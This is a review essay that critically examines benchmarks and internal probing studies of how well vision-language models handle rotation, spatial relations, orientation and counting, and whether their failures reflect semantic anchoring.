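The human scores come from 16 people who answered a sample of 60 questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the hard questions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the models have no coherent understanding of space. The design may have made the hard questions easier in one respect, because each wrong option differs from the right one by one change, while two wrong options usually differ from each other by two. A model would therefore often be right if it picked the option most similar to the other three, without looking at the original solid.

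On hard completion questions, some models scored far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B scored 10.50%, so some feature of the wrong options must have led it to choose them.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate network to convert the picture into a description of the solid, had a language model work out which view the question required, and used graphics software to draw that view. The VLM only had to find the option that matched the drawing. With this help, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 95.28% on easy questions and 80.92% on hard ones.

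The experiment can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the models' problem is perception rather than reasoning, because the software also rotated the solid. A model that perceived the solid perfectly but couldn't work out how it looks when rotated would have improved just as much. Comparison is also a weakness. Even with the rotated view drawn for it, GPT-5 answered only 69.08% of the hard rotation questions correctly, although errors in the drawings could account for some of the failures.

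These models were poor at the spatial transformations in *PURESPACE*, but every object in the benchmark is abstract, so the results don't show whether familiar objects would have helped.

### From photographs to unfamiliar scripts

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) ask the same geometric questions about pictures with different amounts of meaning, a comparison that the other benchmarks lack. Their benchmark, SERGE, has 800 pictures of seven subjects, such as dogs, guitars and houses, divided equally among photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. It also has 52 printed English letters, 52 handwritten ones, and 1,623 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, including Latin, Greek, Glagolitic and Braille.

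Each question shows two images. In half of the pairs, the second image is a transformed copy of the first, and in the other half it is a transformed copy of something else. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50%, and accuracy equals balanced accuracy. The researchers used three transformations:

- **Rotation:** They turned the second image and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?"
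- **Scale:** They shrank the second character to between 10% and 90% of its original size and asked whether the two were the same character.
- **Identity:** They left the image unchanged and asked whether the two characters were the same.

They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four open Qwen models. The table shows the accuracy on rotation.

| Pictures | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
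|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.50% | 92.67% | 64.58% | 50.25% | 77.67% | 59.42% |
| Art | 99.50% | 94.17% | 55.08% | 50.08% | 63.50% | 50.25% |
| Cartoons | 98.17% | 90.33% | 60.67% | 50.25% | 70.08% | 51.42% |
| Sketches | 92.25% | 86.50% | 52.83% | 50.42% | 57.25% | 52.25% |
| Printed English | 74.25% | 89.32% | 65.81% | 50.11% | 52.67% | 51.07% |
| Handwritten English | 67.84% | 68.27% | 55.98% | 50.00% | 62.50% | 50.85% |
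| Omniglot | 75.55% | 76.90% | 56.64% | 51.01% | 54.17% | 50.72% |

People found the task easy. Nine participants judged 60 pairs from five scripts, including Malayalam and Armenian, without error. They took an average of 2.28 seconds for printed English and 2.91 seconds for Malayalam.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models lack a robust grasp of geometry and depend on "semantic anchors", meaning that recognising the content helps a model to answer correctly. In the altered pictures of animals and logos, however, recognising the content led models to the wrong answer.

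The low scores came almost entirely from answering "no" too often. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 0.50% of the rotated photographs, although it correctly named the object in every photograph when asked. Because it failed even with objects it could name, a lack of meaning can't be the whole explanation.

The scale results fit the researchers' conclusion better. All six models scored at least 98% on printed English and 95% on handwritten English, but between 74.21% and 82.56% on Omniglot. GPT-5.2 dropped from 98.79% on printed English to 79.72% on Omniglot. Colour and texture can't explain this, because all of these images show black strokes on white. The visual complexity of a script doesn't explain much either, since its correlation with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was only −0.18. Shrinking a character could destroy fine detail, but two of the models did worse on Omniglot at every size.

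On the identity task, all six models scored 100% on printed English, and five scored above 96% on Omniglot. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 81.33% on Omniglot, and Qiu and colleagues attribute its errors to memorised knowledge of familiar scripts. Yet when they gave the same model pairs of identical pictures of objects, it judged 84.50% of the sketch pairs to be the same, but only 7.00% of the photograph pairs. The photographs should have been easier if more meaning made images easier to match.

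None of these studies of bare shapes and symbols tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### When more "yes" answers are a real gain

Qiu and colleagues also added two solved examples to the prompt, one pair that was a rotation and one that wasn't. The examples came from scripts they weren't testing. With these examples, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepted many more rotated Malayalam characters.

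| Model | Examples | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 34.04% | 93.62% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 85.11% | 91.49% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | None | 6.38% | 97.87% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Two | 51.06% | 65.96% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy is (34.04% + 93.62%) / 2 = 63.8% without examples and (85.11% + 91.49%) / 2 = 88.3% with them. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's is (6.38% + 97.87%) / 2 = 52.1% without examples and (51.06% + 65.96%) / 2 = 58.5% with them.

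The percentages correspond to 47 pairs of each kind. When given examples, GPT-5.2 correctly answered yes for 24 more rotated-character pairs and wrongly answered yes for only one more pair of different characters, so it became much better at distinguishing the two kinds. Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly answered yes for 21 more rotated-character pairs but wrongly answered yes for 15 more pairs of different characters, which mostly reflects a greater tendency to answer yes.

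Qwen2.5-VL-32B's balanced accuracy still rose by 6.4 points, but this small gain may only mean that the model answered yes more readily. Suppose the model answers yes when its evidence that a pair matches passes a threshold. If the threshold is extremely high, the model answers no to almost every pair and scores about 50%, however good its evidence is. Lowering the threshold then raises the score, even though the evidence hasn't improved.

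Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates the quality of the evidence from the threshold with the measure

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

The false positive rate is 100% minus the true negative rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. d′ assumes the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds.

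GPT-5.2 became much better at distinguishing the pairs, with d′ rising from 1.11 to 2.41. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's d′ went from 0.50 to 0.44, so a lower threshold for answering "yes" is enough to explain its whole improvement. These values are rough, especially the 0.50, which depends on three correct "yes" answers and one wrong one.

GPT-5.2 also improved from 53.8% to 82.7% on Braille and from 62.1% to 93.1% on Anglo-Saxon runes. It could probably already compare unfamiliar shapes fairly well, and the examples probably just clarified the question, since two examples from unrelated scripts can't have made Malayalam or Braille familiar. The original scores therefore understate its geometric ability. The examples didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose true positive rate fell from 38.30% to 34.04% on Malayalam and from 50.00% to 26.92% on Braille.

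The researchers also showed the models a grid of other characters, each at four angles. This raised GPT-5.2's true positive rate on Malayalam further, to 97.87%, but lowered its true negative rate to 72.34%. Its balanced accuracy was 85.1%, slightly worse than with the two examples. With the grid, Qwen3-VL-30B had a true positive rate of 87.23% but a true negative rate of only 23.40%, for a balanced accuracy of 55.3%.

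The researchers also reworded the question, asking Qwen2.5-VL-32B to choose between the statement that both images showed the same character, with one rotated, and the statement that they showed different characters. On printed English, its true positive rate rose from 5.98% to 80.98%, with no false positives. On Omniglot, it rose from 13.47% to 88.80%, but the true negative rate fell from 94.93% to 39.11%. The new wording emphasises whether the characters are the same, which a model can decide for English letters by naming them. These results are some of the best evidence from the rotation tests that recognition helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy barely changed with the wording.

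### Does familiarity explain the drop?

Familiarity does not seem to be the main influence on rotation scores, because models did not consistently do better on English letters than on Omniglot, most of whose characters are much less familiar. GPT-5.2 scored 74.25% on printed English and 75.55% on Omniglot, a difference well within the uncertainty of the printed English score. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B were clearly better on printed English than on Omniglot, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on handwritten English (68.27%) than on Omniglot (76.90%).

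The drop from photographs to sketches is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. The models could still name nearly all of the sketched objects, but the sketches lack colour and texture. A photograph of a brown dog on green grass has the same colours after a rotation, whereas a photograph of something else usually has different ones. A model could therefore match many of the photographs by colour alone, without recognising the dog or working out the rotation. Testing the same photographs in black and white would show how much this matters.

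A better comparison is between sketches and written characters, since both consist mostly of lines on a plain background. The main results alone are a poor basis for it, because they use rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees for sketches and 10 to 90 degrees, in steps of 10, for characters. But Qiu and colleagues also tested the pictures of objects at the smaller angles, and these results strengthen their case.

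| Model | Sketches, 90° to 270° | Sketches, 10° to 90° | Omniglot, 10° to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 57.25% | 73.07% | 54.17% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.83% | 76.00% | 56.64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.25% | 95.61% | 75.55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.50% | 90.30% | 76.90% |

When rotation angles were matched, all four models scored at least 13 points higher on sketches than on Omniglot characters, so the difference in angles does not explain the gap. Before matching, Qwen3-VL-30B had scored slightly lower on sketches, but only because larger rotations were harder for it.

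Meaning is only one possible cause of that gap. A sketch of an elephant has more lines than most characters, which gives a model more to match. Sketches of different objects are also easier to tell apart than two characters are. Printed English letters are highly meaningful, yet GPT-5.2 scored about 21 points lower on them than on sketches. For that model, the amount of visual detail fits the results better than familiarity does.

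Qiu and colleagues also looked at how Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about rotation. The model named the letter C before confirming its rotation, but analysed the lines and curves of an unfamiliar Gujarati character. This fits the idea that the model uses names when it has them, although its written explanations may not reflect how it reached its answers.

A probe suggests that the encoders do capture rotation. Given the vectors for a character and its rotated copy, it identified the correct angle out of nine between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 11.1% by chance. The probe scored 83.3% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder, while the full model scored 50.72% on the rotation questions for the same characters. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the full model fails to use rotation information from its encoder, because the probe saw only genuine rotations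 and had to identify the angle, while the model had to determine whether the characters were the same.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches with descriptions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog." They left the vision encoder unchanged and included no examples of rotation. On new sketches, the model's true positive rate for rotation rose from 12.72% to 81.50%, while its true negative rate stayed at 100%.

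Qiu and colleagues take this as direct confirmation that the language model needs meaning to access geometric information. The result does show that the unchanged encoder provided enough information to match the pairs. But the fine-tuned model may have matched them by naming the object in each image, which wouldn't require judging the rotation. It may also have become more inclined to say yes. The test can't rule this out, because the true negative rate was 100% both before and after fine-tuning.

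Training the same model on sketches with descriptions that name no object, such as the number of lines, would show whether the names mattered. Testing it on pairs of different dogs, with one rotated, would also show this, because naming both "dog" would give the wrong answer. Experiments that compare shapes with and without names test this more directly.

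## Benchmarks of spatial relations, orientation and counting

Most spatial benchmarks use pictures of ordinary things instead of bare shapes. Their questions are about which object is on the left, which way a person turned or how many cups are on a table. A low score alone doesn't show that a model answered from the objects' identities. Whether a benchmark can show that depends on how its designers chose the pictures.

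### Guessing that the cup is on the table

Liu, Emerson and Collier (2023) built one of the first large tests, *Visual Spatial Reasoning*. It has about 10,000 photograph-caption pairs, with captions such as "The cat is behind the laptop", and the model must classify each caption as true or false. Guessing gives 50%, and people scored above 95%. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best early model, LXMERT, scored 70.10%. Models did especially badly on captions about which way an object faces.

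In the same year, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues tested word order in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*. Models had to choose between captions with the same words in different orders, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". On captions about relations, CLIP was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits CLIP's contrastive training, because a batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in word order.

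Some of these questions are also too easy because a model can answer them without the photograph, such as by rejecting the claim that grass is eating a horse. Questions about position can have the same flaw. Suppose a test shows photographs of cups and tables and asks whether the cup is on, under, to the left of or to the right of the table. If the cup is on the table in 90% of the photographs, a model that always answers "on" scores 90% without using the images.

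In *What's "Up" with Vision-Language Models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) made this guess no better than chance by photographing the same two objects in each of four arrangements. A model that always answers "on" is right for one photograph in four. They also scored the photographs in sets of four, giving credit only if all four answers were right. Always answering "on" then scores 0%, and random guessing scores (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%.

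BLIP scored 56% on What's Up, while people scored 99%, although BLIP had nearly matched people on a standard test of questions about images. Only about 800 of the benchmark's roughly 5,000 photographs belong to sets that show the same two objects in four different arrangements. The rest come from existing collections.

The control makes a high score much more informative, because a model can't get whole sets right without using the arrangement. It helps less in interpreting a low score. A model that says a cup under a table is on it may have relied on where cups usually appear, but it may also have failed to locate the cup or to connect the word "under" with a position.

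*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of tasks to 14, including relative depth, counting and matching points between two views. People scored 95.7% on its roughly 3,800 questions. GPT-4V, the best model at the time, scored about 51%, compared with 38% for guessing.

### Cluttered scenes

Later benchmarks are harder and use more varied pictures. The table gives the best result that each research team reported in its main comparison.

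| Benchmark | Questions | Guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatiaLab, multiple choice | 1,400 | 25% | InternVL3.5-72B, 54.93% | 87.57% |
| SpatiaLab, open answers | 1,400 | Near 0% | GPT-5-mini, 40.93% | 64.93% |
| RotBench, smaller set | 200 | 25% | GPT-5, about 73% | About 98% |
| BabyVision | 388 | About 9% | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% | 94.1% |

SpatiaLab covers relative position, depth and occlusion, orientation, size, navigation and three-dimensional geometry, with five types of question in each category. Its pictures contain an average of 21 objects, of which 12 are only partly visible. Wasi and colleagues chose such scenes because they think simpler benchmarks make models look better than they are.

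The clutter makes SpatiaLab more realistic but its scores harder to interpret. More than half of the questions depend on a specific colour, pattern or other detail, so a model that answers wrongly about two objects may have misjudged their positions or picked out the wrong objects.

GPT-5-mini scored 54.29% on the multiple-choice questions, doing best on relative position (62.74%) and worst on size (44.84%). It answered only nine fewer questions correctly than InternVL, so their ranking means little.

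Wasi and colleagues stress that models lost 10 to 25 points when they had to write their own answers, but people lost almost 23 points, more than GPT-5-mini (13 points). Since people's scores also fell, the drop probably comes largely from the questions or the marking. If people fail on a third of the open questions, some of those questions may have more than one reasonable answer.

*SPHERE* (Zhang, Ng and colleagues, 2025) has about 2,300 questions on everyday photographs, arranged in stages. The first stage tests single skills, such as judging position or distance, the next combines them, and the last requires reasoning about a physical situation. Models handled simple directions better than distance, changes of viewpoint and physical reasoning. Testing in stages helps to locate the cause of a failure. If a model can't judge which of two objects is nearer, that is enough to explain its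 failure on a question that combines distance with counting.

### Changing the viewpoint

When a person facing the camera turns to their own left, they turn to the viewer's right. A question that asks only which way the person turned therefore has two defensible answers, and a benchmark that accepts only one will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by stating the viewpoint in every question. It has 2,739 questions of 51 types, using household objects, cars, faces and computer-generated tabletop scenes. The simplest tasks ask whether two pictures show the same car, and the hardest ask how a cluttered table would look from another side. Questions have two to four options, so guessing would score 25% to 50%, and people scored 91.2%.

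Tests of 43 models showed a strong bias toward the camera's viewpoint, poor performance on rotation, and inconsistent answers to equivalent questions. For example, a model may be asked whether a mug is in front of a puzzle cube, and then whether the cube is in front of the mug. A model that always answers "yes" gets one of the two right, so its 50% accuracy reflects no knowledge of the scene.

Another variation uses questions that can be answered from the text alone. For example, a question states that a clamp is in front of a marker pen from the front view, and asks which would appear closer from the back. The answer is the marker. Zhang and colleagues found that models failed on this purely verbal inference too. Some errors about viewpoint therefore don't come from how the model processes the picture or from recognising the clamp.

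Models tended to be less accurate on tasks that took people longer. If semantic anchoring caused most of the errors, model accuracy should depend more on how strongly the objects suggest a wrong answer than on how long people need to work out the right one. The correlation is only indirect evidence, but it fits a general difficulty with spatial transformations better than it fits anchoring.

### Sideways photographs

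Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested orientation by showing models each of 350 photographs upright and rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise, and asking for the angle. The people and objects are the same in all four versions, so a model can't get all four right by recognising them.

The table shows results on the smaller set of 50 photographs, without a prompt for written reasoning. The last column gives the average result for the two sideways positions.

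| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | Sideways average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 50% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% | 36% |

A model that can detect that a photograph is sideways but guesses the direction at random would average 50% on sideways photographs, and no model in the table does better. The individual scores for 90 and 270 degrees mostly reflect which of the two answers a model gives more often, so neither GPT-4o's 65% on one nor its 21% on the other is good evidence of how well it distinguishes them.

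A second test confirms this for two of the models. Niu and colleagues showed the models only sideways photographs and asked whether each was turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. Their table shows that GPT-4o was right on 248 of 300 counter-clockwise photographs and 41 of 300 clockwise ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 48%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a balanced accuracy of about 49%. GPT-5 was less biased on a smaller version of this test, but this did not improve its performance on the four-way question.

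Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its sideways average only from 50% to 55%. Adding captions, depth maps or object coordinates did not reliably help the models that received them.

A more successful method was to ask about several rotated copies of a photograph, subtract the added rotation from each answer, and take the majority. For example, turning a photograph that is already at 270 degrees by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees produces copies at 270, 0, 90 and 180 degrees. A model that recognises upright and upside-down pictures, but calls every sideways picture "90", answers 90, 0, 90 and 180. Subtracting the added rotations gives 90, 270, 270 and 270, so the majority answer is correct. This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on photographs turned by 270 degrees from 21% to 86%.

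The procedure only works when the possible angles are known in advance, and it needs four answers for each photograph. It still shows that GPT-4o could extract enough information to determine the orientation when something else did the rotation and subtraction. A model with image-editing tools might do the same by itself, but Niu and colleagues did not test this.

The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers discarded photographs that at least two of three human judges got wrong, and the scores come from those same judgements. With only 50 photographs, the models' scores are uncertain by more than ten points in either direction. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap of almost 50 points on sideways photographs.

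### Counting ordinary objects

Counting the cups on a table tests a model's ability to count with little help or interference from what it has learned about the objects, because tables have no usual number of cups. Counting a dog's legs is a less direct test, because dogs usually have four.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) include three counting tasks among the 22 kinds of visual puzzle in *BabyVision*. They took the ideas from children's textbooks and developmental tests, and left out pictures that depend on text or cultural knowledge. The models ran at their highest reasoning setting, without added tools.

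| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 24.1% |
| Count copies of a pattern | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% | 6.7% |
| Count stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

Stacked blocks are especially hard to count because some are hidden behind or beneath others. Counting only the visible blocks gives too low a number, so a viewer has to work out the shape of the whole stack. Pothiraj and colleagues (2025) also found sharp drops in accuracy on *CAPTURe*, a benchmark in which models count partly hidden groups of objects.

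Even without hidden objects, larger numbers are harder for several reasons. One is that small errors add up. If a model registers each object correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of an exactly right count of n objects is about

pⁿ

If a model counts each object correctly with probability 0.97, independently of the others, it counts every object correctly 89% of the time for four objects, 74% for ten and 54% for twenty. Its totals will be right slightly more often, because missing one object and counting another twice cancel out. A model can therefore be reliable on small groups and unreliable on large ones even if its accuracy per object stays the same.

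Objects in larger groups also tend to be smaller and more crowded, so they are more likely to overlap or lose detail. The training data is another likely cause, since captions mention small numbers more often than large ones. In the Go board experiment by Pang and colleagues, the model never gave the right number for boards with more stones than it had seen in training.

Most counting tests mix these causes together. *Beyond Counting*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, introduces EmojiGrid, a benchmark that could help to separate them. It has 6,930 counting questions about 500 pictures of emojis in grids, mostly from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8. A full 4 by 4 grid and a 6 by 6 grid with 20 empty cells both contain 16 emojis, but in pictures of the same size, the emojis in the second grid are likely to be smaller. Lower accuracy on the second grid would point to size or spacing as a cause. Comparing a half-full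 8 by 8 grid with a full one would test the effect of number while keeping cell size the same.

### What newer models score

The low scores on basic visual puzzles mentioned earlier come from BabyVision. In January 2026, they seemed to show a severe and general weakness. On a shorter, 20-puzzle version, most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. By July, models with access to Python had almost reached the adult score.

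| Model | Python | BabyVision score |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | – | 94.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 14.2% |

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published the scores with Python when it released Kimi K3. All five models used very high or maximum reasoning.

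With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two regions pixel by pixel or trace a line with code, so these scores don't measure how much the models' own vision has improved. Kimi's table has no BabyVision scores without Python, but it has scores with and without it for ZeroBench, another set of difficult visual questions. On ZeroBench, the same five models got 17–23% of the questions right in at least one of five attempts without Python, and 34–46% with it. Tools probably account for a substantial part of the improvement on BabyVision too.

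The distinction may not matter to someone who wants a visual puzzle solved, and models that can use tools now largely solve BabyVision. BlindTest, the set of simple drawings of lines and circles, is also nearly solved. But other tests still show large weaknesses. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test of basic visual perception, the five models scored between 47.2% and 59.7%. Kimi gives no human score, so it is unclear how much of the gap to 100% is due to the difficulty of the questions.

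*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (May 2026) also found substantial gaps between people and models on 1,505 questions about everyday scenes. Extra reasoning gave only limited benefits. On BabyVision, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 22.2% and the ordinary version 19.5%. Reasoning in words seems to help much less than tools that work directly on the image.

The SpatiaLab and RotBench results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Neither these studies nor Kimi's table includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

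### Coloured markers can change the ranking

Many spatial questions refer to a particular point or object, and benchmark designers often mark it on the picture. BLINK, for example, marks two points and asks which is closer to the camera. *Perceptual Taxonomy* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws coloured boxes and asks whether the object in the green box is to the left or right of the object in the blue one.

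Markers are useful for studying semantic anchoring because the question doesn't have to name the objects, but their appearance affects the results. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tested nine models on two tasks with marked images and found that changing the markers from red to blue could reorder the models. Slightly larger markers raised InternVL3-8B, a small open model, to the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro or above it. The amount of image compression could also change the ranking.

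A marker's colour has nothing to do with depth or position, so a ranking that depends on it does not reliably measure spatial ability. Comparisons between kinds of question have the same problem. If a model does worse on marked points than on named objects, it may be having trouble with the markers rather than the geometry. Repeating the test with several marker designs would show how much of the difference remains across designs.

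### Which low scores could be evidence of anchoring

Semantic anchoring can cause an error only when recognising the object or scene suggests a particular wrong answer. The benchmarks can therefore be sorted by whether anchoring could explain their low scores.

| Does recognition suggest an answer? | Benchmarks | Meaning of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never | BabyVision, counting in EmojiGrid, tabletop scenes in SpinBench | Mostly weaknesses other than anchoring |
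| Yes, and the arrangement varies while the objects stay the same | Controlled photographs in What's Up, RotBench | Possibly anchoring, if errors favour the usual arrangement |
| Sometimes, without a systematic control | SpatiaLab, SPHERE, BLINK | Unclear |

A mustard bottle is no more likely to be on the left of a puzzle cube than on the right, so knowledge of mustard bottles can't explain a model's mistakes about their positions in a random tabletop scene. The low scores on stacked blocks in BabyVision likewise show a weakness in geometry or counting, but they don't show that models rely on meaning over geometry.

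In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 88.63% when it had to match objects in real photographs to descriptions, and 58.85% on questions that required several reasoning steps. A typical multi-step question asks which object could serve as a step stool. The answer depends on what the objects are made of and how they are used as well as on their shape, so the gap between recognition and reasoning doesn't measure geometry alone.

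What's Up could provide better evidence, because it includes both usual and unusual arrangements. If a model were much better at recognising a mug on a table than the same mug under it, and usually answered "on" when it got the second photograph wrong, anchoring would be a good explanation. The overall score of 56% can't show this. Repeating the photographs with two plain blocks would also help, since "under" might be harder to judge whatever the objects are.

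In RotBench, models were almost perfect on upright photographs. GPT-4o mostly confused the two sideways positions with each other, so it detected that those photographs were not upright and failed at a later step. A model that simply anchored on "upright", the usual orientation of photographs, would have called the sideways ones upright too.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B may be a different case. On the larger set of 300 photographs, it recognised 99% of the upright ones and 5% of the upside-down ones. This pattern could reflect an expectation that people stand on their feet, or an inability to tell the top of a picture from the bottom combined with a bias towards answering "upright". When Niu and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, its accuracy rose to 34% on upside-down photographs and fell to 88% on upright ones.

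## Measurements inside the models

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B calls an upside-down photograph upright, its answer doesn't show whether it failed to detect the orientation or detected it and gave the usual answer anyway. Researchers try to settle such questions by measuring the model's internal processing. This requires access to the weights, so the studies below used open models, mostly small ones, and none tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. In nearly all the studies, the models answered immediately, without written reasoning or tools.

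### How a probe works

To find out whether a model's vectors distinguish four legs from five, a researcher could build a probe in four steps:

1. Show the model several hundred pictures of animals with a known number of legs.
2. For each picture, save the vector h at one chosen place, such as the encoder's output or the 15th layer of the language model.
3. Find weights w and a number b that make w·h + b positive for five-legged animals and negative for four-legged ones.
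4. Test the result on pictures that played no part in step 3.

If a probe that predicts the number of legs from a model's vectors is right 95% of the time, the vectors contain information that correlates with the number of legs. Some probes need no training. For example, a researcher can match a point in one picture with one of four points in another by comparing the vectors of the patches at those points and picking the candidate with the highest cosine similarity.

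### Encoders compared with the models built on them

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison between the information in an encoder's vectors and a VLM's answers in *Hidden in plain sight: VLMs overlook their visual representations*. They tested CLIP, SigLIP, a network trained on ImageNet labels, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Each encoder was connected to the same language model, Vicuna v1.5. Training had changed only the connector, so each encoder was identical inside and outside the VLM. The researchers ran six tasks on the encoders' vectors and on the VLMs, then gave the VLMs the same questions with a blank image. The table shows averages over the four encoders.

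| Task | Guessing | Encoder | VLM | VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two images of one scene | 25% | 67.6% | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 25% | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 33.4% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 50% | 86.2% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Pick the picture in the same art style | 50% | 73.1% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
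| Find the odd object among three or four | 25–33% | 54.3% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

On most of these tasks, the VLMs did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, and they chose the answer letters in similar proportions. Much of their apparent visual judgement therefore came from the language model's response bias. This bias isn't semantic anchoring, because a blank image shows no object to recognise.

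Some tasks were easier for the encoder than for the VLM, though. For depth, the researchers trained an extra network on a depth data set. For the matching tasks, they compared the encoder's vectors at the exact coordinates of the points, whereas the VLM had to find the labelled dots first. Some of the gap may therefore come from the VLM's difficulty in finding the dots.

Fu and colleagues looked for the source of the gap by fine-tuning one part of the VLM at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, changing the same number of parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks. On the matching tasks, it also increased attention to the labelled points, which is consistent with the original models having trouble finding them. Learned prompts of up to ten vectors gave only small gains. The connector and the language model's layers generally preserved the visual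 information.

An encoder works unusually poorly with a language model that has had no training on images. But Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder to work with the rest of the model, showed the same kind of drop. The choice of encoder mattered less than one might expect. DINOv2 had the best vectors for five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it did not come first in any of them.

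The encoders also did poorly on some tasks. SigLIP's vectors matched parts by function only 24.8% of the time, no better than guessing, so on that task there was no readable information for the language model to lose.

### Visual tokens inside the language model

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) followed the visual tokens further, using LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B. Each layer of a language model runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In each head, a token has a key, which helps determine how much other tokens draw on it, and a value, which is the content they receive. Tokens can draw only on earlier ones, so when the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the values of the visual tokens contain nothing from the question.

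The researchers used these values for six tasks, such as outlining an object or matching a part of one animal with the same part of another. In LLaVA-OneVision, the best values outperformed the visual tokens given to the language model on all six tasks, scoring 46.1 against 36.9 on matching parts. The language model's earlier layers therefore add to the visual information. Values from later layers did worse, probably because those layers are mainly involved in producing text.

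Some visual detail was lost before it reached the language model. LLaVA-OneVision's developers started with a SigLIP encoder and trained it further with the rest of the model. The original SigLIP scored higher on all six tasks than the trained encoder and its connector together, for example 59.1 against 51.1 on labelling image regions. The comparison doesn't show whether the detail was lost in the encoder or the connector.

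Liu and colleagues then counted how often a model answered wrongly even though its values gave the right answer. This happened on 33.3% of questions about art style, 18.5% of those about visual similarity and 7.5% of those about matching parts. Chance could account for much of the art style figure. Those questions have two options and the model got 46.2% of them wrong, so random guesses on the ones it missed would be right on about 23% of all the art style questions.

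The model was wrong on 64% of questions about matching parts, so the questions with correct values make up only about 12% of its errors. Unused information explains a much smaller share of these errors than of errors about the general look of a picture. Counting a dog's legs also depends on particular parts, so a readout gap measured on art style is weak evidence about errors in counting.

### Image pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

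In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that the encoder causes the problem. They searched large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images whose CLIP vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose DINOv2 vectors have a similarity below 0.6. They then looked for visible differences in each pair and wrote questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

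The resulting benchmark has 150 pairs of pictures, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing gives 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points below people.

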